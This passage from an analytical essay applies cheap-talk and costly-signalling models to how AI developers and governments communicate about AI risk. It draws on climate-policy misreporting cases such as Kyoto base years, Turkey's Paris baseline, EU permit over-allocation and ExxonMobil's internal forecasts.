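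Customers may take the warnings seriously too. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses pay more for access to safer models because unsafe ones cause them losses. A developer that described its own models as dangerous would have to charge less for them, and the leader in the example would lose its gain if the lower price cost it 10 units.

These limits matter much less if the rule is cheap for the leader. If it cost the leader 5 instead of 40, its profit would rise to 245, and it could tolerate an 18% chance of a ban. But even a cheap rule can become a burden later. Yandle notes that when technology changes, firms can find themselves "hamstrung by the very rules that protected them". His example is AT&T, whose inventions helped create new markets that regulation barred it from entering. A state that campaigned for a frontier limit while behind would face the same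 problem, because the limit would bind it as soon as it caught up.

A company can avoid some of these risks by saying that AI in general is dangerous but that the company itself is unusually careful. This lets it support a rule for the whole industry without frightening its own customers.

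## How much can anyone learn from statements that cost nothing to make?

A regulator who knows that a firm has reason to exaggerate can still learn something from its warnings, as long as the two don't want very different things. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much in *Strategic Information Transmission*, which models cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make, bind no one and can't be verified. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that theorists model verifiable information differently, by assuming that speakers can withhold the truth but can't lie about it. Even an auditor can't check whether a firm's professed concern is sincere, so its statements of concern are cheap talk unless something else makes them costly.

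### Low, medium or high

The model has a sender with private information and a receiver who has to act without it. Suppose the sender is a leading AI firm that would profit from strict rules, and the receiver is a regulator.

1. The firm learns how serious the risk is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the true figure θ. Beforehand, every figure is equally likely.
2. The firm sends the regulator a message.
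3. The regulator chooses a level of caution, a, on the same scale.

The regulator wants its level of caution, a, to match the risk, θ, so its loss is (a − θ)². The firm wants the regulator to be somewhat more cautious than that, so the firm's loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is the firm's bias. Both sides know b.

Suppose b is 0.05. If the regulator believed exact figures, a firm that knew the risk was 0.30 would report 0.35. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.05 from every report, the firm would add another 0.05 to make up for it, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

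Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose the firm can only call the risk low, medium or high, and the regulator responds with caution of 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A firm that knows the risk is 0.30 wants caution of 0.35. The response to "medium" is much closer to that than the response to "high", so the firm truthfully reports "medium".

The regulator responds to each message with the middle of the range that the message covers, because that minimises its expected loss. At the dividing line between two messages, the firm must be indifferent between them, so the caution it wants there must lie halfway between the regulator's two responses. If the line is at t, and the ranges below and above it have widths w₁ and w₂, then

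t + b = t + (w₂ − w₁)/4, which means w₂ = w₁ + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it, or 0.2 in this case. Three ranges with widths of w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4 must add up to 1, so w is 0.133 and the dividing lines fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges will not fit, because the increases alone would add up to 1.2.

| Firm's bias (b) | Most messages that can be credible | Dividing lines | Share of the regulator's expected loss that the messages remove |
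|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

If the bias is 1/4, the upper of two ranges would have to be wider than the lower by the whole length of the scale, which leaves no room for a lower range. The firm would then send the same message whatever the risk, so listeners would learn nothing from it.

If the bias is small, however, three crude messages are enough to prevent most of the loss the regulator would expect if it heard nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that credible messages divide the scale into ranges. Under further assumptions, the receiver also learns more when the two sides' preferences are more alike, provided they use the most informative set of messages. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that such sets of messages exist, but confirmed the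 result.

The two sides may settle on something less informative. At a bias of 1/20, two messages divided at 0.40 would also be credible. The regulator might even ignore everything the firm said, and then the firm would have no reason to choose its words carefully.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) report in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that Jeremy Stein adapted the model to the US Federal Reserve's announcements about future monetary policy and found that they could be credible but not completely precise.

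### Whose alarm is more informative

"High" is the least precise of the firm's three messages because it covers more than half the scale. The firm wants more caution than the regulator does, so near the dividing line between two messages it has a reason to send the more alarming one. It will refrain only if that message would lead to far more caution than even the firm wants. The regulator's response to the alarming message must therefore be well above the line, and the regulator will respond that strongly only if the message also covers much greater risks.

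If a developer instead wants less caution than the regulator, by the same amount, the dividing lines fall at about 0.53 and 0.87. "Low" then covers more than half the scale, while "high" covers only the top 0.13. The regulator responds to "high" with caution of 0.93, compared with 0.73 when the developer wants more caution than the regulator. A regulator thus learns most from a warning by a firm that dislikes regulation, or from reassurance by a firm that wants it.

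This assumes that the regulator knows the firm's bias. That is doubtful for AI firms, which can have reasons both to overstate and to understate the danger. A regulator that can't tell which reason is stronger doesn't know whether "high" means anything above 0.47 or only above 0.87. Much of the dispute between Amodei and Sacks is about whether Anthropic's interests favor overstating or understating the danger. Judging by the model, this is worth arguing about, even though the answer would not show whether Amodei is sincere.

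### Talk before a negotiation

In Fearon's account, states learn nothing from one another's announcements because every state wants to sound determined. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons argued in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (1989) that talk can be informative even when each side wants better terms. A party that admits it is keen to make a deal can expect worse terms, but the other side becomes more likely to keep negotiating. Parties with a lot to gain from a deal may accept that trade-off when others would not.

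Suppose, with invented figures, that a concerned state values an AI agreement at 10. If it says it is keen, the other state will certainly send negotiators, but they will insist that it bear a burden of 6, leaving it a gain of 4. If it says it is not keen, the other state will send negotiators only half the time, but they will settle for a burden of 3, so its expected gain is ½ × (10 − 3) = 3.5. The concerned state therefore does better by admitting that it is keen. A less concerned state that values the agreement at 4 would refuse a burden of 6, so it would gain nothing by saying it is keen. If it says it is not keen, its expected gain is ½ × (4 − 3) = 0.5, so it also tells the truth.

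This honesty is fragile. If the other state sent negotiators 60% of the time to a partner that sounded indifferent, the concerned state would pretend to be indifferent, because it could then expect a payoff of 4.2.

Whether talk helps also depends on the rules of the negotiation. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, prove that talk cannot benefit either side when a seller sets the price of a single good in a single sale. In one of their examples, a buyer values a good at $100, $50 or $10, and the good costs the seller either $40 or nothing. Without talk, the seller always charges $50. If the buyer honestly revealed whether his value was $50, the seller could set prices that left both of them better off on average. But a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by admitting it and can expect to gain $24 by denying it, so the seller ignores what he says. Tucker-Foltz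 and Zeckhauser compare honest negotiators in this position to Cassandra, whose true prophecies nobody believed.

Talk becomes useful again when the two sides have more than one thing to discuss. In another of their examples, a car buyer tells a dealer whether he prefers red or blue before learning the colour of the only car in stock. This raises the dealer's expected profit from $8 to $9 and the buyer's expected gain from $0.50 to $2. By analogy, two governments might credibly tell each other whether they prefer inspections or compute limits, even if neither could credibly say how badly it wanted an agreement.

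### Regulators and investors in the same audience

A firm's public statements about risk reach its regulators and investors at the same time. In Farrell and Gibbons's model of two audiences, a sender knows which of two things is true, and each audience acts on what it believes. The sender is credible to one audience in private if telling it the truth leaves him at least as well off as lying, whichever of the two things is true. He is credible in public if the same holds when his gains and losses from both audiences are added together.

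Suppose an AI firm has built a model that is either powerful and dangerous or modest and harmless. The firm wants regulators to think the model is harmless and investors to think it is powerful. The invented figures below show what the firm gains if each audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

| | Model is dangerous | Model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators believe the truth | −6 | 6 |
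| Investors believe the truth | 8 | −4 |
| Both believe the truth | 2 | 2 |

If the firm spoke to each audience privately, it would tell regulators that any model was harmless and investors that any model was powerful, so neither would believe it. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. If the model is dangerous, the firm loses 6 from stricter rules by admitting it but gains 8 from investors. If the model is harmless, the firm gains 6 from looser rules by saying so but loses 4 in investment. Telling the truth leaves the firm better off by 2 in either case, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is poor.

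The result depends on investors' confidence being worth more to a firm whose model really is powerful, perhaps because such a firm can use the money better. If their confidence were worth 8 to either firm, the firm with a harmless model would do better to call it dangerous, and its public statements would mean nothing either. A public setting also wouldn't help if investors feared regulation and hoped to hear that the model was harmless, because both audiences would then tempt the firm to tell the same lie.

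A second audience can destroy credibility that a firm had in private. A developer that wanted rules to fit the danger might be honest with a regulator in a private meeting. But saying the same things in public might frighten away customers, and if that loss were large enough, the developer would publicly call its model safe whether or not it was. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar point about summit meetings, where speaking in public might leave only "vacuous posturing". An agency may therefore learn more about what a developer thinks from a confidential briefing than from a press conference, but only if the developer has some reason to be honest with the agency.

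A firm may also prefer not to tell either regulators or investors whether its model is dangerous. Suppose that if the firm says nothing, regulators leave it alone and investors still back it. Its payoff is then higher than if it told everyone the truth, by 6 if the model is dangerous and by 4 if it is harmless. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Both candidates may stay with the company as long as neither knows who will get it.

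In their simple model, a sender who is credible to each audience in private is always credible to both in public, but this does not hold in general. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three types of sender and found cases where a sender could convey information in private but no public statement was credible. In a laboratory experiment, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that adding a second audience changed how senders communicated, and that senders conveyed more information in games where theory allowed honest talk to be credible.

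### Signals that cost something

A speaker can become more credible by sending a costly signal, which is any action that someone without the claimed belief would not find worth taking. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier research into how visibly wasting money can widen the range of outcomes in Crawford and Sobel's model. Costly signals need not be wasteful, however, and some are useful in themselves.

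For example, a country can show that it is concerned about climate change by making large enough early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Suppose each unit of cuts costs a country 1 in lost output and prevents climate damage worth 0.6 to a concerned country, which expects to suffer badly, but only 0.1 to an unconcerned one. The net cost per unit is then 0.4 for the concerned country and 0.9 for the unconcerned one. Suppose also that either country would gain 5 if others believed it was concerned, because they would then cut their own emissions further. Early cuts of 5 units would prove nothing, since an unconcerned country would lose 4.5 to gain 5. Cuts of 6 units would cost it 5.4, so only a concerned country would make them. The concerned country would lose 2.4 on the cuts and end up 2.6 ahead, though it would have been better off if others had taken its word.

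Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, show how this can work before a climate treaty. In their model, each country privately knows whether it expects high or low damage, and the treaty's emission targets for all countries depend partly on what negotiators believe each country expects. A country that expects high damage can prove it by cutting emissions early, as long as the net cost of early cuts is lower for it than for a country that expects low damage. Its best choice is the smallest cut that a country expecting low damage would not copy. Brandt and Nannerup suggest that a European Union proposal to cut emissions by 30% might have been such a signal, but they do not test this, and the EU could have had other reasons.

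Even in Brandt and Nannerup's model, looking concerned does not always help a country. If negotiators believe that a country expects high damage, other countries accept deeper cuts, but so does the country itself. Brandt and Nannerup concentrate on the case where the benefit of the others' deeper cuts outweighs the burden of the country's own. Where the burden is greater, the country has the incentive that Samuelson described, and it may deliberately cut too little before the talks to look unconcerned.

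Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, find that an early unilateral commitment to large emissions cuts reduces what countries can still gain by cooperating, and so makes an efficient agreement less likely.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A country offers to pay its neighbour to cut emissions. The neighbour's cuts are worth 10 to the country and cost the neighbour anything from 0 to 6, with equal probability. Only the neighbour knows the exact cost. The country's best offer is 5, which the neighbour accepts 83% of the time. If the country first commits itself to large cuts, the neighbour's cuts prevent less damage and are worth only 6 to the country. The best offer then falls to 3, and the neighbour accepts it only half the time, even though its cuts would never cost more than they are worth.

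Brandt and Nannerup assume that countries will reach a treaty and comply with it, and ask what it will contain. Konrad and Thum ask whether countries will reach an efficient agreement at all. In Brandt and Nannerup's model, countries are unsure how much damage their partners expect, which early cuts can reveal. In Konrad and Thum's, they are unsure about abatement costs, the costs of cutting emissions. In the invented example, the country's commitment reveals nothing about its neighbour's costs.

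However, private information about costs does not always count against early action. In *Climate Policies with Private Information*, Helm and Wirl (2016) take a more positive view of unilateral cuts when countries have private information about what they would pay to protect the climate. In an earlier version, they made abatement costs private as well and still found that countries could have reason to act before negotiations. Whether early cuts are worthwhile seems to depend mostly on whether they change other countries' beliefs enough to make up for leaving less to negotiate.

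An AI developer that slowed down alone might convince its rivals that it was afraid, but they might also see less need to slow down themselves because the field was already somewhat safer. A delay in training could count as a costly signal only if an unconcerned developer would have found it too expensive.

International bodies can also weaken costly signals by publishing cheap talk. *Global Public Goods Provision, Information Dissemination, and Domestic Politics* (Melnick 2024) models political leaders who work harder on problems such as climate change because success persuades voters that they are competent. If an international organisation asks leaders how willing they are to contribute and publishes their answers, voters can judge them by those answers instead. The leaders then have less reason to try, and contributions fall. This suggests that a public register of governments' concern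 about AI could do some harm, at least if voters believed it.

### Reputation and events that happen once

Parties that expect to deal with each other again have a further reason to be honest. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser find that talk can help a buyer and a seller of a single good if they trade repeatedly. Suppose a state gains 3 by lying today, being believed is worth 1 to it in each later round of talks, and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The expected value of its credibility is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., or 9. If the others are sure to find out before the next round, the state loses more by lying than it gains.

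Others may never find out whether a statement about catastrophic AI risk was a lie. Suppose an official privately puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 10% but announces that it is 1%. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe is 90% if his private figure is right and 99% if his public figure is. An observer who started out thinking the two figures equally likely would end the decade only 52% confident in the public one. If others have just a 10% chance of ever discovering a lie, the expected loss from telling it falls from 9 to 0.9, and the state in the example would gain by lying.

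A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against the official, but it might leave nobody to hold him to account and no later talks in which his word would matter. Weather forecasters face far closer scrutiny because they make a new prediction every day and soon see whether it was right. Scoring rules, which reward forecasters for accuracy, also depend on frequent and prompt outcomes.

Concern for its reputation can still keep a firm honest about things outsiders can check within months, such as whether it reported an incident promptly or postponed a release when it said it would. A good record on such matters earns a firm some trust. But the firm built that record where lies were likely to be discovered, so the record is weaker evidence that the firm would be honest about catastrophic risk, where a lie could benefit it more and would probably go undiscovered.

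## How did governments and firms misreport in climate politics?

Outsiders can check a country's emissions within a few years, so official claims have been far easier to test in climate politics than in AI so far. Many disputes have been about the baseline, the level of emissions or activity from which a promised reduction is measured.

Suppose a country will emit 120 units in 2030 if it does nothing, and it promises to emit 20% less than its own published projection. The size of the cut it must make depends on the number it publishes.

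| Published projection | Limit after a 20% "cut" | Real cut needed | Allowances to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (honest) | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| 150 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 | 128 | 0 | 8 |

A country that publishes 150 can keep its promise by doing nothing. If it publishes 160 and the agreement allows trading, it can also sell 8 units to a country that would otherwise have had to cut. In general, a promised cut of a fraction r costs nothing if

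published projection = true projection ÷ (1 − r).

A government can meet a pledge to cut emissions 20% below its projection without doing anything to reduce them if it exaggerates the projection by 25%. To do the same with a 50% pledge, it would have to double the projection, which other governments are more likely to notice.

Negotiators can avoid projections by measuring changes in emissions from a past year, but they then have to choose the year and need emissions data for it. Slechten notes that the 1992 UN climate convention required clear emissions data from industrialised countries but not from developing ones.

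### Kyoto's base year

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrialised countries' emissions for 2008 to 2012, in most cases to a percentage of their 1990 emissions. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, which dated from just before the Soviet economy collapsed. By the time of the Kyoto conference, Russia's emissions had fallen by more than a third and Ukraine's by about half. From 2008 to 2012, Russia's emissions were still about a third below their 1990 level and Ukraine's more than half below. Russia's allowances for the five years came to 16.6 billion tonnes and Ukraine's to 4.6 billion, which left them with a combined surplus of roughly 8 billion tonnes that critics called "hot air". This was well over a year's emissions for the European Union.

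Other formerly communist countries benefited even more, because the rules let them choose an earlier base year. Poland and Bulgaria chose 1988, Romania chose 1989, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987.

The Russian surplus seems to have been a concession to get Russia to take part, and it would be wrong to call it a deception. The other delegations knew that Soviet industry had collapsed, and the 1990 figures were not the problem. Russia could have misled them only by claiming to expect a recovery that it privately doubted, and in 1997 a strong recovery by 2010 was reasonable to expect. The US Senate had voted its objections before the conference, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Without the Americans, the protocol could not come into force unless Russia joined, and a limit that forced Russia to make real cuts might have kept it out.

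The surplus could still do harm, because a government could buy spare allowances instead of cutting emissions at home. Japan bought 30 million tonnes' worth from Ukraine in 2009. But most of the surplus was never sold, and governments later limited how much of it countries could carry forward.

Australia's concession was less obvious. Its limit was already generous, at 108% of 1990 emissions, and in the last hours of the conference it also won a clause on land clearing. The clause let countries whose land use and forests had been a net source of emissions in 1990 add emissions from land-use change to their base year. It didn't name any country, but it mattered far more to Australia than to any other, because Australian farmers had cleared a lot of forest in 1990 and had since cleared less.

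Australia's base-year emissions were about 548 million tonnes, including about 131 million from land clearing. Its limit was 108% of that total, or about 591 million tonnes a year. Without land clearing in the base year, the limit would have been 449 million. If land clearing fell to 50 million tonnes, other emissions could rise 30% above their base-year level without breaking the limit. Something close to that happened, and Australia finished the period with about 128 million tonnes of unused allowances.

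Australia got its high baseline by bargaining hard over what to count, without making a false statement. Its officials had private information, since they knew much more about Australian land clearing than other delegations did. But the clearing had really taken place, and anyone could read the clause in the treaty that counted it.

### Pledges below "business as usual"

A government has more freedom when its baseline is a projection of future emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. Many developing countries promised to emit less than they would under "business as usual", meaning their projected emissions without new climate policies.

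In 2015, Turkey pledged to cut its 2030 emissions by up to 21% from a projected 1,175 million tonnes, to 929 million. It had emitted about 440 million tonnes in 2012, so even the full cut would allow its emissions to more than double.

To match the projection, emissions would have had to grow by about 5.6% a year for 18 years. They had grown by about 3.9% a year between 1990 and 2012, while the Turkish economy expanded quickly. The table compares actual emissions in the first half of the period, in millions of tonnes, with the projection and the pledge, assuming steady growth in each.

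| | 2012 | 2021 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 440 | 719 | 1,175 |
| Pledge of 2015 | 440 | 639 | 929 |
| Actual emissions | 440 | 564 | |

In 2021 Turkey emitted about 155 million tonnes less than its business-as-usual projection, and 75 million less than the path to its pledge allowed. It ratified the Paris Agreement only in October of that year. In 2023 it raised the promised cut to 41% but kept the business-as-usual projection of 1,175 million tonnes. The new limit of 695 million tonnes was still 23% above its 2021 emissions.

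Part of the gap may reflect real effort, since Turkey built many wind and solar plants. Part of it was bad luck, including a currency crisis in 2018 and the pandemic. A government that hopes for fast growth may also sincerely expect high emissions. But the projected growth was well above anything Turkey had sustained, the error was in Turkey's favour, and the government kept the old figure in 2023, when it could see that the figure was far too high. Honest error is therefore a poor explanation for at least the later pledge. Showing that officials misstated their beliefs in 2015 would require a lower forecast from the same ministries at about the same time.

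A government can weaken a climate pledge without changing the percentage, as Mexico did in 2020. In 2015 it had promised that its 2030 emissions would be 22% below a projected 973 million tonnes. The revised pledge kept the 22% but raised the projection to 991 million, which allowed Mexico to emit 14 million tonnes more. Greenpeace challenged the revision in court, and the court suspended it.

Nobody can fine a country for such a pledge. *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith, 2025) explains that the agreement relies on reputation. Countries report their progress, a "global stocktake" reviews the collective result every five years, and other governments and activists can shame countries that seem to have fallen short. In the paper's model, observers see each country's effort imperfectly, so they may shame even a country that has kept its promise. An inflated baseline protects a government from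 both deserved and mistaken shaming, because it makes the limit so loose that the country will almost certainly appear to have met it.

Melnick and Smith also find that a party that dislikes climate policy may set an ambitious target it does not intend to meet, because voters will expect its greener opponents to honour the target at voters' expense. They begin with the British Conservatives, who pledged in 2020 to cut emissions by 68% from 1990 levels and then postponed some of the necessary measures before an election. That would fit the theory, but an ordinary change of mind would explain it equally well. So neither an ambitious pledge nor a weak one proves how concerned a party is about climate change.

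### Too many permits in Europe

The first phase of the European Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007, required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. Each government decided how many permits its plants would get, subject to European Commission approval, and gave nearly all the permits away. Since no one had yet measured emissions plant by plant, governments relied heavily on companies' own figures and on growth projections. The companies knew that higher figures would probably bring them more free permits, and each government knew that a generous plan would help its industry compete with rivals elsewhere in the Union.

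The first verified emissions figures, published in spring 2006, showed that plants had emitted less than their permits allowed. The price of a permit fell from about €30 to less than half that within days. By the end of 2007 permits were almost worthless, partly because companies could not save them for the next phase.

Spare permits do not prove that governments handed out too many, because companies may have cut their emissions. If A is the number of permits, E is actual emissions and B is what emissions would have been without the system, then

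surplus = A − E = (A − B) + (B − E).

The first bracket is over-allocation and the second is the real cut in emissions. Everyone can observe A and E, but B has to be estimated, so researchers can disagree about how to divide the surplus. A. Denny Ellerman and Barbara Buchner's *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2008) found that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3% below the number of permits, and concluded that over-allocation and real cuts had both contributed. Barry Anderson and Corrado Di Maria's *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (2011) used earlier industrial emissions to estimate B for each country. Over the three years, it found over-allocation of about 280 million permits and real cuts of 247 million tonnes. It also found that emissions in some places were a total of 107 million tonnes higher than they would have been without the system, possibly because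 companies were unsure how future rules would treat them.

Over-allocation was real, at around 4% of all permits, but it was only part of the explanation. Neither paper can show how much of it came from deliberate exaggeration. Projections can be too high because forecasters are optimistic about growth, and a few governments, including Britain's, Spain's and Italy's, gave their plants fewer permits than the plants turned out to need.

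The plans for the second phase, from 2008 to 2012, are more suspicious, because governments now had verified emissions figures. Estonia asked for 24.4 million permits a year, although its plants had emitted only 12.6 million tonnes in 2005. Poland asked for 284.6 million after emitting about 203 million tonnes. The Commission cut Estonia's request by nearly half and Poland's by more than a quarter. Both countries sued, and in 2009 a European court ruled that the Commission had gone beyond its powers by substituting its own figures for theirs. Polish plants went on to emit about 200 million tonnes a year. Recession does not explain why Poland's forecast was so much higher, because its economy kept growing through the financial crisis.

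### Costs that came in lower than expected

Governments and firms can also exaggerate their abatement costs. Slechten includes political costs and lost opportunities as well as the price of equipment, so the total is hard for outsiders to observe.

Whether a firm gains by overstating or understating the cost of cutting pollution depends on the policy. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) cites Kwerel's result that firms would understate their costs if the regulator planned to charge a fee for each unit of pollution, and overstate them if it planned to issue tradable permits. A regulator that thinks cuts are expensive will set a higher fee, which firms would have to pay, but under a permit system it will issue more permits.

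The best-known American example is the acid rain programme of 1990, which used permits. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide were as high as $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 a permit cost about $150. Some of that difference may be strategic, but much of it was not. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a power station's exhaust, worked better than engineers had expected. Many boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, where analysts had assumed 5%. Railway deregulation also made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport, which would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the programme.

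To find out whether such errors are systematic, the same three researchers compared official forecasts with later studies of what rules had cost. The published version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), reports that the forecast of total costs was too high for 14 of 28 rules and too low for only 3. These forecasts came from regulatory agencies, although the result is often quoted against industry. According to the 1999 version, the researchers left out industry's own estimates because firms might have strategic reasons to inflate them. That version also mentions an earlier consulting study in which both the US Environmental Protection Agency and industry tended to overestimate the cost of pollution equipment, industry by somewhat more, but the study's data were too aggregated to prove much.

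The details in the 1999 version, which covered 25 rules, also make the pattern less damning. Harrington and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it. The two main federal agencies overestimated the cost per unit of pollution about as often as they underestimated it. Their forecasts of total cost were too high mostly because the rules removed less pollution than planned. When the government limited emissions from coke ovens in the 1970s, for example, companies spent far less than expected because many did not fully comply.

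Harrington and colleagues give several other innocent explanations:

- Companies invent cheaper methods once they have to comply. One official estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle if the government set a strict limit on a chemical residue. They changed their practices, and only three cows had to be destroyed.
- Agencies often soften a rule shortly before it takes effect and don't update the estimate.
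- An agency that expects to be sued has a reason to publish the highest plausible cost, so that nobody can accuse it of hiding the burden.
- A firm that is asked what a rule will cost may simply quote the price of existing equipment, because it isn't worth paying engineers to find something better until the rule is final.
- Companies complain loudly when an official estimate is too low. Nobody has the same reason to complain when it is too high.

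The last of these shows how honest officials can publish biased figures. Even if their first drafts were too high as often as too low, industry would help them correct only the low ones. Agencies also depend on companies for much of their data, so an official can sincerely believe an estimate that includes a company's strategic exaggeration.

Industry lobbying may make an accurate cost estimate look false. If companies say that a rule will be ruinous and win a two-year delay, cheaper ways to comply may appear in the meantime. The companies will then seem to have exaggerated, although their estimate might have been about right for a rule that took effect at once.

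Public works seem to show the opposite pattern, since they usually cost more than forecast. Harrington and colleagues suggest one reason is that an agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, whereas companies usually have different goals from the agency regulating them and will protest if it makes a rule look too cheap.

Later research has not strengthened the case against the forecasters. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 further comparisons and found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs and a similar tendency to overestimate benefits. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed research on 13 major rules and found that few of the studies provided much evidence about total costs. When a company predicts that a safety rule will be very expensive, there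 is some reason to expect the actual cost to be lower, but little reason to conclude from the prediction alone that the company is lying.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists expected

It is unclear whether inflated baselines and costs were deliberate misreporting, because nobody knows what the forecasters privately believed. For the oil company ExxonMobil, internal documents provide some evidence of private beliefs. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) examined 32 internal documents written between 1977 and 2002 and 72 scientific publications by company scientists. In seven internal memos and five published papers, they found 16 forecasts that gave both a future path of temperature and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. Company scientists had produced 12 of the 16 with models they had built or run themselves, mostly with academic partners.

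Supran and colleagues compared each forecast with measured temperatures up to 2019. They first compared the rate of warming, then the amount of warming for a given increase in the heat trapped by greenhouse gases. In the second comparison, wrong guesses about future emissions did not count against a climate model. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were consistent with what happened. On average, the forecasts predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists.

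They also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% means a perfect match and 0% means it did no better than predicting no warming. The company's own models averaged 72% on the first method. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

The scientists' confidence is stronger evidence of a gap between private belief and public statement than the accuracy of their forecasts, which attracted most of the attention. A company that told the public there was nothing to worry about would have contradicted its scientists even if they had sincerely predicted too much warming. The scientists' forecasts had an uncertainty of about 21%, not much more than the 16% in independent work, and they ruled out the possibility that human activity was causing no warming. Ten internal reports and one published paper also estimated when that warming would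 become detectable, and the middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years.

In public, the company described the science very differently. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody yet understood climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2004 the company said that scientific uncertainties still limited its ability to judge the human role in recent warming. Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon had forecast in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C.

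A 1988 internal memo suggests that misreporting was a policy at Exxon. It proposed that the company should "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Its spokesman Todd Spitler said that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions", and that critics had recast "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign (Common Dreams printed the statement at length). Scientific American reported that he also told reporters the company's climate research had led to nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 peer-reviewed ones that it had made public. ExxonMobil's statement also cited a court case, which the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called misdirection. The company did win a New York case that accused it of misleading people over climate change, according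 to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, but that case concerned what it had told investors about the cost of future climate rules.

Five of the 12 documents with forecasts were published papers, so ExxonMobil did not keep its science secret. But few people read conference papers on climate models, and many more heard the chief executive or saw the company's newspaper advertisements. The company told the public something different from what it told experts, and the papers make it harder to believe that it was simply unaware of what was in them.

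It is less clear what particular executives believed. An Exxon scientist briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect in 1977, and the briefing that contained the 1982 forecast circulated widely among managers. But Raymond made his statements about two decades later, and the published record can't rule out that he had a biased but sincere belief that his scientists were wrong. The paper discloses that two of the three researchers have given expert input in lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check their figures by comparing the forecasts with the temperature record. The documents are strong evidence that ExxonMobil as an organisation misrepresented what it knew, but weaker evidence that any one person lied.

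Melnick (2025), in *Information and Climate (In)action*, traces how ExxonMobil later changed its message. Its pamphlets rejected climate science in the late 1990s, its 2014 report acknowledged climate risks, and by 2023 its chief executive supported carbon pricing. In Melnick's model, interest groups misreport most when the public thinks the danger is moderate. If people see little danger, there is no policy to stop, and once they see great danger, the drawbacks of deceiving them outweigh the benefits. One company's history can't confirm the model, but the model is a reason not to assume that denial will rise or fall steadily as evidence accumulates.

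### Where the comparison with AI fails

All these cases depend on measurement. Turkey publishes an inventory of its emissions, inspectors verify the figures for European power stations, and Supran and colleagues could compare the forecasts with four decades of temperature records. No such record exists for catastrophic AI risk, and researchers have not agreed on a unit for measuring it. If a developer said that its safeguards had halved the risk from a new model, both the original and the reduced risk would be its own estimates.

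Harrington and colleagues explain that researchers can't observe what would have happened without a rule, so a baseline is always partly a matter of judgement. Some promises by AI developers have the same problem. Outsiders may eventually learn when Anthropic began the training run it says it has delayed, but only Anthropic knows how firm the original November date was. In that respect, the delay is more like a pledge to cut emissions below a business-as-usual forecast than a pledge to cut them below their 1990 level. Nothing suggests that Anthropic padded its schedule, and an auditor who had seen the schedule in advance could confirm the original date.

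The lessons about cost carry over better to AI. If developers say that a mandatory 60-day wait would cripple them, and Congress imposes one, their later revenue and release dates will give some idea of whether they were right. An overestimate could again have an innocent explanation, since developers would presumably find uses for the waiting time that they hadn't foreseen.

Private beliefs about the danger itself are the hardest to compare. Outsiders learned what Exxon's scientists had thought because journalists uncovered the company's memos in 2015, up to 38 years after the scientists wrote them. Melnick remarks that outsiders normally can't observe what interest groups know at a given time. Leaks or lawsuits could open an AI company's files sooner, but the files might be harder to interpret. In 1982 an Exxon scientist wrote of "unanimous agreement" among scientists about the effect of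 more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, so his memo reflected more than his own opinion. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, even within a single company. A memo that put the chance at 20% would show only what its author thought, and the chief executive could truthfully say that he had read it and disagreed.

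## How do claimed domestic constraints and chosen negotiators shift the burden?

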